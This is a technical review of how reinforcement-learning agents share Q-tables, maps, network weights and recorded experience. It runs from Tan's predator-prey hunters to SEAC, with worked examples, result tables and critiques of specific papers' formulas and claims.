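- One hunter keeps the only Q-table. The other sends it each sensation, receives an action and reports the reward, so the table gets two updates per step instead of one.
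- Each hunter keeps its own table, and every 10, 50 or 200 steps both replace their tables with the entry-by-entry average.
- A hunter that catches the prey sends the other its whole *episode*, the sequence of sensations, actions and rewards that led to the capture. The receiver replays the sequence to update its own table.
- Two novices receive episodes from an expert that always takes the shortest path to the prey.

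All four methods sped up learning, but none changed the hunters' final performance, because each hunter could find a good policy by itself. The expert's episodes helped most, which is evidence that the sender's competence matters. Modern action advising applies the same idea to single decisions. Tan found no conclusive difference among the other three methods. The best interval for averaging policies depended on how far the hunters could see.

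Hunters with different fields of view can exchange episodes but not policies. A policy is a table with one row for each state that its owner can distinguish. A hunter with a visual depth of 2 has no separate row for a prey four cells away. It uses its default row for any prey at least three cells away, whereas a hunter with a depth of 4 uses its default row only for prey at least five cells away. Averaging the two default rows would combine entries learned for different situations.

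An episode records what happened, and the receiver can translate each step into its own states before learning from it. Where the sender saw a prey four cells away, a short-sighted receiver enters "nothing in view". Episodes from a short-sighted sender translate less completely, because it never recorded the distant prey. Tan inferred that episodes suit mixed groups, but the demonstration used an expert, so it tested a difference in skill rather than in sensors.

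The methods also differ in how much communication they require. A hunter that sees four cells in each direction needs a little over six bits to encode the prey's position, two for the action and one for the reward. Its Q-table has 328 entries and takes about 13,000 bits at 32 bits per value plus the labels. By Tan's method of counting, two such hunters would each send at most the following amounts.

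| What the hunters share | Bits per hunter per step |
|---|---|
| Sensations and actions (scouting) | 8.3 |
| One common policy | 9.3 |
| Episodes | 9.3 |
| Tables, averaged every 200 steps | about 66 |
| Tables, averaged every 10 steps | about 1,300 |

The traffic from sharing episodes or tables grows with the number of receivers, but if the hunters use a common policy, each hunter's traffic stays the same as the group grows.

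### Why averaging can waste experience

Tan suggested, but did not test, that a hunter might adopt another's decision only where it lacked confidence in its own. *Non-Reciprocating Sharing Methods in Cooperative Q-Learning Environments*, a later tabular study by Cunningham and Cao, shows how much such selection can matter. Eight agents started from the same cell of an 8 by 8 maze and looked for the same goal. Under one rule, experience counting, each agent counts how often it has tried each action in each cell. After each step, all the agents adopt, for each action in each cell, the value held by the agent with the highest count.

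| Method | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | 44.98 |
| Averaging all tables after every step | 37.94 |
| Experience counting | 12.37 |
| One common table | 12.24 |

The averages cover 60 episodes from the start of learning, so they measure learning speed. As in Tan's experiment, every method eventually led to the same policy.

Most of the gap arises because averaging shrinks each agent's updates. All eight tables are identical after each averaging. If one agent then tries an action and lowers its entry by 0.8 while the other seven leave theirs unchanged, the next averaging leaves that entry 0.1 lower than before in every table. A common table would keep the full 0.8. Averaging therefore spreads each discovery to everyone but keeps only an eighth of it, which cancels much of the benefit of having eight explorers. With two hunters, as in Tan's experiment, half of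 each change survives, so the methods are harder to tell apart.

Cunningham and Cao also tested an agent that averaged its table with those of peers that learned independently and ignored the agent's table. With only one such peer, the agent learned more slowly than it would have alone. If the agent has learned that an action is worth −4 and the peer, which has never tried it, still has 0, averaging at each step moves the agent's value to −2, then −1, then −0.5. The peer's zero means "unknown", but averaging treats it as an estimate. A shared ontology that includes a count of visits removes this ambiguity.

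The lone agent did better when it watched its peers' tables and credited a peer with experience whenever an entry changed. It needed 29.84 steps on average with seven independent peers, compared with 44.98 alone, and 12.75 when the seven peers used experience counting among themselves.

### One policy for agents that compete

Tan's hunters could not block each other. Berenji and Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, retested the common policy with agents that compete for rewards. Their agents crossed rough ground to reach sites whose rewards expired after a while, and the first to arrive took the reward. The agents graded each site on scales such as near or far and rich or poor, and learned values for the 16 combinations instead of using a plain table. The table gives the average reward per step, net of travel costs, with the number of training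 steps in brackets.

| Set-up | Independent agents | One common policy |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents in separate worlds | 7.61 (600) | 7.63 (200) |
| Three agents in one world | 6.73 (400) | 3.80 (200) |
| Two agents in one larger world | 3.23 (200) | 1.61 (200) |
| The larger world, split into a half for each agent | 5.48 (200) | 6.24 (200) |

In separate worlds, three agents that pooled their learning for 200 steps performed as well as agents that had each learned alone for 600, the linear speedup that theory predicts. When travel was penalised more heavily, the pooled agents did slightly better (6.32 against 6.04).

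In a single world, the common policy reduced the agents' reward. The three-agent comparison was uneven because the independent agents had trained for twice as long, but the common policy also halved the reward in the two-agent comparison, where all agents had 200 steps. Berenji and Vengerov attribute the loss to reduced diversity, since agents with identical preferences choose the same sites and get in each other's way. Two further results support this explanation. Agents that shared a policy only with a counterpart in a parallel world did about as well as the independent agents (6.68) after half the training. Sharing helped again once each agent had its own half of the world.

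### Prey that only two hunters can catch

Tan's third experiment changed the capture rule to require two hunters, each in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to move straight towards a prey. The pair succeeded when both happened to chase the same one and received penalties when they did not, and their results kept fluctuating. An independent hunter's state is the same whether its partner is beside it or far away, so it cannot learn to behave differently in the two situations.

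Tan then added the partner's relative position to each hunter's state. For a hunter that sees four cells in each direction, this raises the number of states from 82 to 82 × 82 = 6,724, and a third hunter would raise it to about 551,000. The hunters visited each state less often and learned more slowly at first, but they overtook the independent hunters within the first thousand of 10,000 trials. Hunters that also reported their sightings and locations to each other had even more states, and they learned slowest at first but performed best by the end.

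The ranking was the same with a single prey, even though running straight at it might seem sufficient. Tan suspected that the partners had learned to herd the prey but did not analyse their movements. The learning curves show typical runs, not averages, so the final ranking is better evidence than exactly when one curve overtook another.

Two hunters can also coordinate through a single learner that values their actions jointly. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared this with independent learning. Two predators chased two prey on an 8 by 8 grid. Both sides learned, every learner saw the full state, and the agents sent no messages. The table shows how many steps the predators needed, up to a limit of 200, when all agents moved at the same speed.

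| | Prey learn independently | Prey learn centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Predators learn independently | 24.9 | 113.2 |
| Predators learn centrally | 54.4 | 48.6 |

Atif and colleagues conclude that central learning has no consistent advantage, and these results support that. Independent predators had no consistent advantage either, since they took more than twice as long as central ones against centrally trained prey. Both patterns persisted when either side could move at double speed.

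A large table and limited training may have handicapped the central learner. Its table has 25 entries per state, one for each pair of actions, while an independent predator's has five. Four agents on 64 cells can stand in about 15 million arrangements, but 40,000 training episodes of at most 200 steps allow at most 8 million state visits. Many rows must therefore have stayed empty, which hurts the larger table more.

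Each predator also acts on an average of the joint values over its partner's possible actions. Suppose the predators earn 10 if both go left or both go right, and nothing otherwise. The joint table records this, but each predator's average is 5 for "left" and 5 for "right", so averaging removes the information they need to coordinate.

### What tables leave out

An update to a table changes only one entry. Researchers can therefore trace a difference between two groups to what the agents exchanged, and they can repeat a run hundreds or thousands of times. But a hunter that knows how to approach a prey three cells away has learned nothing about a prey four cells away until it or a peer has tried that case. Much of the benefit of sharing between tabular agents comes from filling such gaps. A neural network generalises between similar states, so a lone learner has fewer gaps to fill, and a borrowed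 transition can also change its behaviour in states that neither agent has visited. Tabular experiments cannot show whether sharing helps neural-network agents less or harms them more.

Tan expected the conclusions to hold for autonomous learning agents in general, but listed several problems that the hunting task had avoided. The prey never learned to escape, and clever prey would give the hunters far fewer successes to learn from. Tan also kept the tables small by having each hunter attend only to the nearest prey and the nearest partner. He left open whether agents could learn for themselves what to attend to and what to communicate.

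## Grid-world experiments with agents that share maps, goals and network weights

In a framework published in January 2025, Du and colleagues settled by hand most of the questions about attention and communication that Tan left open. Every agent keeps a map of the whole world in shared terms, and hand-written rules determine what it sends and accepts. The agents are neural networks that train with no central component, and their goals may differ. The framework assumes both a shared ontology and a bounded environment, so its experiments provide direct evidence of how useful those assumptions are.

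### A map with an age for every entry

An agent's *mental state* is a list of all the cells in the world, so on a 10 by 10 grid it always has 100 entries. Each entry holds the cell, a label (empty, obstacle, object, agent or unknown) and the time since the agent last visited the cell. For an obstacle, which no agent can enter, this is presumably the time since the agent last saw it.

The policy takes the agent's position, its goal and a summary of the map as inputs. To compute the summary, the program turns each cell's position into 64 numbers and its label into 16, joins them into a row of 80, and averages the rows of all the cells.

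This averaging discards most of the map. The average of the joined rows is the average of the position numbers followed by the average of the label numbers. Every map lists the same cells, so the position part never changes, and the label part depends only on how many cells carry each label. Swapping the labels of an obstacle at (4,2) and a free cell at (4,3) therefore leaves the summary unchanged. If the program follows the published formula, a peer's report of an obstacle at (4,2) raises the receiver's count of obstacles by one but gives its network no information about where the obstacle is.

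### The formula for ageing knowledge

Du and colleagues want agents to take account of the age of what they know, which they call time awareness. They assign each cell the value

u = e^(d/2),

where d is the time since the last visit and grows by 0.01 per step. The agents use u in two ways. It multiplies the cell's row in the map summary, which lets the ages of the entries affect the result, though the network could still hardly work out which cell is blocked. The average of u over the map also serves as an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that an agent gives itself on top of the reward from the environment. When an agent moves, it receives

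r = 0.9 × (external reward) + 0.1 × (average of u),

and the external reward is higher the closer the agent is to its goal.

The published formula conflicts with the text around it. Du and colleagues write that the value of an observation decays after the agent makes it, and that the bonus increases when the agent explores new cells or revisits old ones. But in the formula as printed, u grows with time. The table compares the printed formula with the same formula with a minus sign, over the maximum episode length of 300 steps.

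| Steps since the last visit | As printed, e^(d/2) | With a minus sign, e^(−d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 4.48 | 0.22 |

With the printed sign, an agent that returns to a cell after 300 steps lowers the cell's value from 4.48 to 1, so updating its map reduces its bonus. With a minus sign, the same visit raises the value from 0.22 to 1, as the text describes. The printed version could also make the reward for a move exceed 1, which Du and colleagues give as the maximum. A missing minus sign is the most likely explanation, but it is unclear which version the agents trained with.

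### What happens when two agents meet

Agents communicate when one comes within another's observation range. The exchange has three phases, which Du and colleagues call share, reason and aggregate.

In the share phase, an agent broadcasts its goal. Agents with the same goal are its *peers*, and they send it the contents of their maps and the weights of their actor and critic networks. An agent with a different goal but relevant knowledge is an *advisor*. It finds the shortest path to the receiver's goal on its own map and sends the cells along that path. Advisors do not send their weights, because they trained those weights for another goal.

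In the reason phase, the receiver merges the maps cell by cell. If it has no entry for a cell, it takes the sender's. If both have one, it keeps the more recent. Suppose A's map shows (4,2) as empty from 80 steps ago, and B's shows an obstacle there from 5 steps ago. After sharing, both maps show the obstacle. The record keeps its age when it is shared, so an agent that later passes it on does not present old information as new. Because "unknown" is a separate label, a gap in one map cannot dilute knowledge in another, as it did when Cunningham and Cao's agents averaged their tables.

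A newer record can be less accurate than an older one. For example, a five-step-old entry "agent at (4,2)" replaces a twenty-step-old "empty", although the other agent has probably moved on and the cell is empty again. The rule also treats all senders equally, so a robot with a faulty sensor would overwrite correct entries if it had passed by more recently.

Before merging, the receiver also decides whether to accept each peer's network weights. It compares its own map with the peer's using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries the maps share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. An entry counts as shared only if both the cell and its label match. The receiver accepts the weights if the similarity is at most 0.5.

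Suppose A knows 40 cells and B knows 30, they have the same goal, and 10 entries are identical. If the other entries are for different cells, the two maps together contain 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 entries. The overlap is 10/60, or about 0.17, so the agents average their weights. Each then has a map of 60 cells. If they meet again at the next step, their overlap is close to 1 and they do not average. The test also prevents agents that travel together from averaging at every step.

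Du and colleagues introduced the test to make agents learn from peers with new knowledge, but it measures only how much the maps differ, not how competent the sender is. Two agents that know the same 40 cells but label 14 of them differently have an overlap of 26/54, or 0.48, and average their weights, even if one of them is wrong about those cells. An expert and a beginner with identical maps would exchange nothing, while a beginner that has explored a distant corner would pass its poor policy to an expert.

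In the aggregate phase, the receiver replaces each weight θ by

0.9 θ + 0.1 × (average of the selected peers' weights).

If a weight is 0.50 in A's network and −0.30 in B's, it becomes 0.42 in A's and −0.22 in B's. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64. Du and colleagues chose the small factor after seeing poorly performing agents make others perform worse, and they recommend keeping it as low as possible.

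Network weights make up most of the message. Based on the published layer sizes, the weights of an actor and a critic together take about 300 kilobytes, roughly two thousand times as much as a map of 100 cells with labels and ages.

### Five kinds of agent in four worlds

Du and colleagues tested the framework in four grid worlds. The Base worlds measure 10 by 10 cells and the Large ones 20 by 20. Obstacles stay in place in the Easy versions, while some appear and disappear in the Hard versions. Three agents start far apart and train for 100 episodes. Several agents may stand in one cell, so they affect each other only through what they send. This avoids the crowding that hurt Berenji and Vengerov's agents when they shared a policy.

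The five kinds of agent each add something to the one before:

- Independent agents learn alone, with no map.
- Map agents also keep a mental state.
- Timed agents add the ages of the entries and the intrinsic reward.
- Sharing agents add communication without regard to goals. All of them act as advisors, so they exchange observations but no weights.
- Goal-aware agents distinguish peers from advisors, and peers average their weights.

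The score is the reward per step, averaged over agents and episodes. The first table gives the results when all agents had the same goal.

| Same goal | Base-Easy | Base-Hard | Large-Easy | Large-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.118 | 0.176 | 0.233 | 0.243 |
| Map | 0.135 | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.225 |
| Timed | 0.132 | 0.198 | 0.239 | 0.236 |
| Sharing | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.237 |
| Goal-aware | 0.139 | 0.191 | 0.229 | 0.235 |

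In the second scenario, two agents had one goal and the third had another.

| Two goals | Base-Easy | Base-Hard | Large-Easy | Large-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.134 | 0.203 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| Map | 0.144 | 0.220 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| Timed | 0.112 | 0.223 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| Sharing | 0.163 | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| Goal-aware | 0.144 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.233 |

The goal-aware agents scored higher than the independent agents in all four comparisons in the Base worlds but lower in all four in the Large worlds, although Du and colleagues conclude that their framework progressively improves on independent agents. With two goals, the independent agents had the highest score of all in both Large worlds. With one goal, the sharing agents came last in Large-Easy, and the independent agents beat the goal-aware ones in Large-Hard. Du and colleagues nevertheless write that, with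 one goal, the sharing agents excelled in Large-Easy and the goal-aware agents in Large-Hard.

Timed agents are the same as communicating agents except that they do not communicate, so comparing the two isolates the effect of communication. Du and colleagues report that communication improved results in three of the four worlds in both scenarios, but the tables show an improvement in only one world per scenario, by 0.001 in Large-Hard with one goal and by 0.051 in Base-Easy with two goals. Combining goal awareness with weight averaging recovered some of the loss, but goal-aware agents still beat timed agents in only three of the eight comparisons.

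Most of these gaps are too small to support a ranking. The reported spreads run from 0.03 to 0.07, and in seven of the eight columns even the gap between the best and worst kind of agent is smaller than the spread of either. In the eighth, Base-Easy, the gap is 0.051 and the spread is 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that averages over several training runs can mislead because randomness in the starting weights and the environment changes the results so much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a later analysis of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues, in which comparing average scores from five runs per game made a worthless change look beneficial about half the time.

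Another problem is that, by the published equations, the score includes the intrinsic reward. Independent and map agents get none, whereas timed, sharing and goal-aware agents collect it with every move. It adds at least 0.1 per move with the printed sign and up to 0.1 with a minus sign, so it can exceed every difference in the tables. It can also distort comparisons between agents that all receive it. If exchanging maps cuts the average age of an agent's entries from 200 steps to 100, then without any change in behaviour the agent's bonus falls by about 0.107 per move with the printed sign, or rises by about 0.024 with a minus sign.

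The other problem is that a high score does not mean an agent reached its goal. Scores are higher in the Large worlds than in the Base worlds, but Du and colleagues observed that agents in the Large worlds reached their goals in only a few episodes. They add that goal-aware agents tended to take fewer steps and succeed more often in Large-Easy with two goals. Success rates would test the framework much better than these scores.

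### Sharing weights only with agents that have the same goal

Ten months later the same group published a simpler design that avoids the problem with the bonus. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the agents keep no maps and receive no intrinsic reward. Each agent knows its position and its goal, and it sends only its network weights. The receiver mixes them with its own by the same kind of weighted average at every step when a suitable partner is available, without the overlap test.

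The world is a grid of connected rooms with doors. In the first experiment, Agents 1 and 2 had the same goal and Agent 3 had a different one. The table shows how many steps each agent took to reach its goal, depending on which agents exchanged weights.

| Who exchanges weights | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 243 | 178 | 166 |
| All agents, at any distance | 214 | 223 | 179 |
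| All agents within observation range | 219 | 174 | 171 |
| Agents with the same goal, at any distance | 126 | 101 | 166 |
| Agents with the same goal, within range | 171 | 136 | 166 |

Sharing with everyone helped Agent 1 a little but slowed Agent 2 by a quarter. Sharing only with the agent that had the same goal nearly halved the steps both agents needed, which is the clearest evidence in either study that shared knowledge should be relevant to the receiver's goal. Independent agents also earned more reward overall than agents that shared with everyone at any distance, a case of negative transfer. The network receives the goal as an input, so a single network could in principle serve both goals. But Agent 3's network has trained on only one of them, so its output for the other goal is largely arbitrary when Agent 1 mixes it in.

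The spreads are again large, from 81 to 114 steps. Agent 3 has the same result, 166 ± 92, in the three rows where it had nobody to share with. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so these runs probably used the same random seed. If so, the spread reflects variation between episodes and doesn't show how much the result would change if the agents trained again.

The step counts also cover only successful episodes. For example, an agent might succeed in 50 of 100 episodes, taking 100 steps each time. If sharing lets it succeed in 30 more episodes, at 300 steps each, its average rises from 100 to 175 steps even though it solves more episodes. If each failure counted as the full 400 steps allowed, the average would fall from 250 to 220. The table could therefore understate the benefit of a method that solves difficult episodes, or overstate the benefit of one that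 succeeds only in easy ones.

Agents that shared with same-goal partners at any distance learned fastest, but their reward declined after levelling off. Agents that shared only with same-goal partners within range were behind for the first 1,300 of 2,500 episodes but ended with the highest reward. Du and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, though loss of diversity is another possible cause. If two agents exchange weights at every step with a mixing factor of 0.1 and do not train in between, the gap between their networks shrinks by about 99% in 20 steps, so they soon explore as one agent would.

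In the second experiment, a fourth agent joined with the same goal as Agent 3. Alone, Agent 3 needed 166 steps and Agent 4 needed 87, perhaps because Agent 4 started closer to the goal. When they shared weights within range, Agent 3 needed 176 steps and Agent 4 needed 101. Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker agent slowed the stronger one. The sender's lack of competence could explain why Agent 4 slowed, but not why Agent 3 did, since Agent 3's partner was the better agent. Both changes are small compared with the spread in the results. Agents 1 and 2, by contrast, both gained from sharing, even though one was clearly weaker.

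The third experiment put ten agents on a 20 by 20 grid, five for each of two goals. Agents that shared weights with same-goal partners within range had a success rate 20% higher than independent agents. This is the most encouraging result for a larger group, and success is a better measure than average reward. Du and colleagues tested only these two kinds of agent in the larger world, so it is unclear whether sharing needed to be restricted to same-goal partners.

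### Why network weights do not line up as map entries do

A shared ontology fixes the meaning of a network's inputs and outputs, but not of its hidden units. The programmer numbers the cells of the map, but hidden unit 17 acquires its role during training, starting from random weights. In another agent's network, unit 90 may have that role instead.

Averaging the weights of two correct networks can produce an incorrect one. Suppose a network should output the distance |x|, where x is the number of columns between an agent and its goal, negative if the goal lies to the left. The network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and its output is their sum. In A's network the weights are 1 and −1, so the first unit responds to goals on the right and the second to goals on the left. In B's network the weights are −1 and 1. Both networks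 give the correct distance for every x, but their average has weights 0 and 0, so it always outputs a distance of zero.

If A and B use a mixing factor of 0.1 instead, A's weights become 0.8 and −0.8, and its distances are 20% too short. After ten exchanges without training in between, they are almost 90% too short. With a small factor the damage builds up gradually, so each agent has time to repair it through its own learning.

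Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, never changes what the network computes. A layer of 128 units, the size in the January framework, can be ordered in about 4 × 10^215 ways. Two agents that learn exactly the same behaviour from separate random starts are therefore very unlikely to have matching weights.

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged the weights of each pair. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it made significantly smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone.

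Averaging separately initialised networks can still work if it continues for long enough. In *Coordination-free Decentralised Federated Learning on Complex Networks* (Valerio, Boldrini and colleagues, 2023), 100 devices trained digit-recognition networks from different starting weights and repeatedly averaged their weights with their neighbours'. The first averaging erased almost everything the devices had learned, but it also made their networks similar, so accuracy then recovered to nearly that of devices that had started with the same weights.

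This may explain how weight averaging could help in the grid worlds. Du and colleagues start each agent from its own random weights, so their agents lack the common start that made averaging safe for McMahan and colleagues. Agents that mix weights from the first step, when they have learned little that averaging could damage, could settle on a common arrangement of units early and then benefit from each other's training. Agents that first meet after long separate training risk losing more of what they have learned. Neither study compares a common start with separate ones, which would be an easy way to test this explanation.

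### Ways to make averaging safer

The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same initial weights. This means copying one file to every robot before deployment, but it is harder for agents that join later or come from different makers. Networks that start with the same weights can still lose their alignment if they train apart for a long time. If agents draw their initial weights independently, averaging also shrinks the spread of the weights, which weakens signals as they pass through the layers. The average of four independent random weights, for example, has half the spread of each one. *Initialisation and Network Effects in Decentralised Federated Learning*, a 2024 study of independently initialised networks, therefore concludes that the best initial weights depend on which agents communicate with each other.

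Valerio and colleagues instead make the size of the step depend on the distance between networks. A device moves towards its neighbours' average by the fraction 1/(D + 1), where D is the distance between its weights and that average. At a distance of 9 it moves a tenth of the way, as in the January framework, but at a distance of 1 it moves halfway, and the fraction approaches 1 as the networks become alike. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) describes another gentle approach, for reinforcement learners. Instead of overwriting its critic with an average, each agent adds a penalty to its training objective for differing from its neighbours' critics, so its own learning can outweigh the penalty.

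Another approach is to match the hidden units before averaging. In the example above, swapping B's two units makes its weights identical to A's, so the average is correct. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives three algorithms for finding such reorderings. They took seconds to minutes to run, and allowed the weights of large, separately trained image networks to be interpolated with no loss of performance. They did not work reliably for thin networks, which may be an obstacle for agents whose layers have only 128 units. Matching is also harder for groups than for pairs. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the evidence supports finding a reordering for each pair of networks, but not one reordering per network that suits a whole group.

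*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robot control policies with memory. The method matches each robot's hidden units to a common reference network, averages the weights, and repeats. It outperformed the alternatives tested by over 50%, and the merged policy performed well on nearly all of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. The robots learned by imitating expert demonstrations, which provide steadier training data than trial and error, so the gain may be smaller for agents that learn by trial and error.

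Designers can also prevent the mismatch by making hidden units distinguishable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks in which the designer freezes some of each unit's weights in a distinctive pattern. The units are then no longer interchangeable, so separately trained copies can be averaged without matching. In effect, this extends the shared ontology to the hidden units. Linear critics achieve the same thing more simply. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues in which the estimated value is a weighted sum of features that all agents compute in the same way. Each weight therefore applies to the same feature in every agent, and averaging the weights is as meaningful as averaging Tan's tables.

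### Differences that alignment cannot remove

Averaging the agents' networks can work poorly if the agents need different policies, even when the networks match perfectly. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) refers to a class of "homogeneous" games in which agents lose nothing by averaging their actors. Agents with different goals fall outside this class unless the goal is an input to the network and every agent has trained on every goal.

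Disagreement about action labels has a similar effect. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, trained six copies of a simulated hopping robot whose action labels differed, so that the same output could drive different joints. Their reported ratios imply that plain averaging earned about 1.46 times the return of a lone learner when the robots formed two groups of three that each shared labels. When all six robots had different labels, plain averaging earned only about 0.70 times the lone learner's return, a case of negative transfer. Robots that shared the lower layers but kept their own output layers earned 2.04 and 2.63 times the lone learner's return in the two settings. A shared ontology for actions therefore mattered greatly to agents that averaged their whole networks, but keeping a small part of the network private made up for its absence.

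The remaining danger is the weak partner that Du and colleagues suspected in their second experiment. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Easy Clients* with eight simulated robots learning to reach goals without a map. Each robot practised in its own arena, and a central server averaged their actor networks. Four of the arenas were empty and four contained obstacles. In one condition, a defective robot in an obstacle arena took random actions. The table shows the success rate of the averaged policy across five kinds of arena.

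| How the server weights the robots | All working | One defective |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 68.7% | 55.0% |
| By the reward each robot earns | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| By improvement and difficulty | 75.5% | 75.6% |

With equal weights, one defective robot in eight lowered the group's result by almost 14 percentage points. Weighting by reward, which might be expected to favour competent senders, did worse than equal weights when all the robots worked, because the robots in empty arenas earned high rewards but had little to teach. Each entry averages only three training runs, and the rise from 57.9% to 67.0% when a robot broke suggests that chance or details of the set-up affected the results. A single robot that trained alone among randomly placed obstacles reached 68.8%, so equal averaging did not beat the best lone learner even when all the robots worked.

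In Tun and colleagues' own method, each robot receives the common policy, tests it in its arena, trains, and tests again to measure the improvement. The server gives more weight to robots with larger gains, and more still if the common policy initially did badly in their arena. The additional test takes about 15% of each round's time. A robot that has not improved still receives at least about a seventh of the weight of any other, so the method reduces the influence of a robot that sends a bad policy but does not exclude it.

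Peers that meet in a corridor have no server and no common policy to measure against, so they cannot use this method unchanged. But an agent could run a few trial episodes with the mixed network and return to its old weights if the mixed network does worse. This test would catch harm from mismatched hidden units, a conflicting goal or an incompetent sender, though it would require extra episodes.

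## Deep-learning experiments that share recorded experience

Sharing recorded transitions avoids mismatched hidden units, because any agent with the same ontology can train its own network on another's records. Tan's hunters similarly updated their own tables from each other's episodes. The difficulty is that the records come from an agent that chooses its moves differently.

### Learning from moves that another agent chose

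Data are *on-policy* for an agent if its current policy produced them and *off-policy* if a different policy did. Actor-critic methods assume on-policy data, in which each action affects the update as often as the agent would choose it.

Suppose that in one cell A goes up 20% of the time and left 80% of the time, while B does each half of the time. Ten visits by A would contain about two moves up and eight moves left. Ten visits by B contain five of each, so A would train on too many moves up. *Importance weighting* corrects this by multiplying the effect of each record by

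w = (probability that the receiver would take the action) / (probability that the sender would take it).

B's moves up get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and its moves left get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Five moves up then count as two and five moves left count as eight, the same as in A's own ten visits.

The weight corrects for differences in how often the agents take each action, but not in how often they visit each cell. It can also be very large or very small when the two policies differ a lot. If A goes up half of the time and B only one time in 50, each of B's moves up has a weight of 25, and a single record can dominate an update. If those probabilities are swapped, the weight is 0.04, so A learns very little from a move that B often makes but A rarely tries.

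Q-learning doesn't need the weight, because its one-step update uses the next action the learner estimates to be best, regardless of what the sender did. Q-learning agents can therefore add each other's transitions directly to their *replay buffers*, the stored transitions they train on.

### The loss of Shared Experience Actor-Critic

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built importance weighting into a method for agents that act in the same world. In Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC), every agent has its own actor and critic and trains on everyone's latest transitions. Agent i adjusts its actor's weights φᵢ to minimise the loss

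L(φᵢ) = − log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; φᵢ) δᵢ − λ Σ wₖ log π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) δₖ,

where the sum runs over all the other agents k. Its parts are:

- π(aᵢ | oᵢ; φᵢ), the probability that agent i's actor gives to the action aᵢ that it took after observing oᵢ;
- δᵢ = rᵢ + γV(oᵢ′) − V(oᵢ), the amount by which the outcome beat the expectation of agent i's critic V, so that a positive δᵢ makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable;
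- π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ), the probability that agent i's actor gives to agent k's action in agent k's situation;
- δₖ, the same surprise for agent k's transition, calculated from agent k's reward but agent i's critic;
- wₖ, the importance weight π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) / π(aₖ | oₖ; φₖ), for which agent i needs to know how probable the action was under agent k's policy;
- λ, which sets how much the others' experience counts.

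With λ = 0 the agents learn independently. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found similar results over a wide range of values of λ.

Suppose B moves up, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and A's critic had predicted 0.3 from that position. The surprise is 0.7. With the weight of 0.4 from the earlier example, the record pushes A towards "up" with a strength of 0.28, compared with 0.7 if A had made the move itself. The critic trains on the same records by minimising the weighted squared surprise.

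This assumes that an update calculated from one agent's experience is useful to the others. The agents must have the same observation and action spaces, which are the shared ontology. The derivation also assumes that each agent can treat its reward as depending on its own action alone, and that swapping two agents' places only swaps their rewards. Christianos and colleagues don't require identical reward functions, but the loss contains the sender's reward, so records from an agent with a different goal would mislead the receiver unless the goal is part of the observation.

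### Foragers and warehouse robots

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC in four environments where most moves earn nothing. Three predators get a reward only when at least two of them are next to the prey. In a StarCraft battle, the reward comes at the end and depends on whether the agents win or lose. Foragers with different skill levels collect food on a grid, and may have to combine their levels to lift an item. Warehouse robots, which see only the 3 by 3 cells around them, earn a point for each shelf they deliver.

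The main baselines were independent actor-critic agents and a single shared policy trained on all agents' data. Christianos and colleagues also ran centralised methods, including MADDPG, whose critics receive all observations and actions during training, and QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into a team value. The table gives average final scores over five training runs. Foraging scores are the fraction of food collected, and warehouse scores are the number of deliveries in 500 steps.

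| Task | Independent | Common policy | SEAC | QMIX | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 2.04 |
| StarCraft, three marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Foraging, 15 by 15 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Foraging, 8 by 8, all must cooperate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 10 by 11 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
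| Warehouse, 10 by 20 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Sharing experience helped most where rewards were hardest to find. It raised deliveries by 12% in the smaller warehouse and by 74% in the larger one, and made no significant difference in the easiest foraging task. In the warehouse, groups of N robots that shared experience began to improve after roughly 1/N of the steps that independent robots needed, which resembles the linear speedup in theoretical results on pooled data. No method solved the StarCraft task, where the SEAC agents learned to run away.

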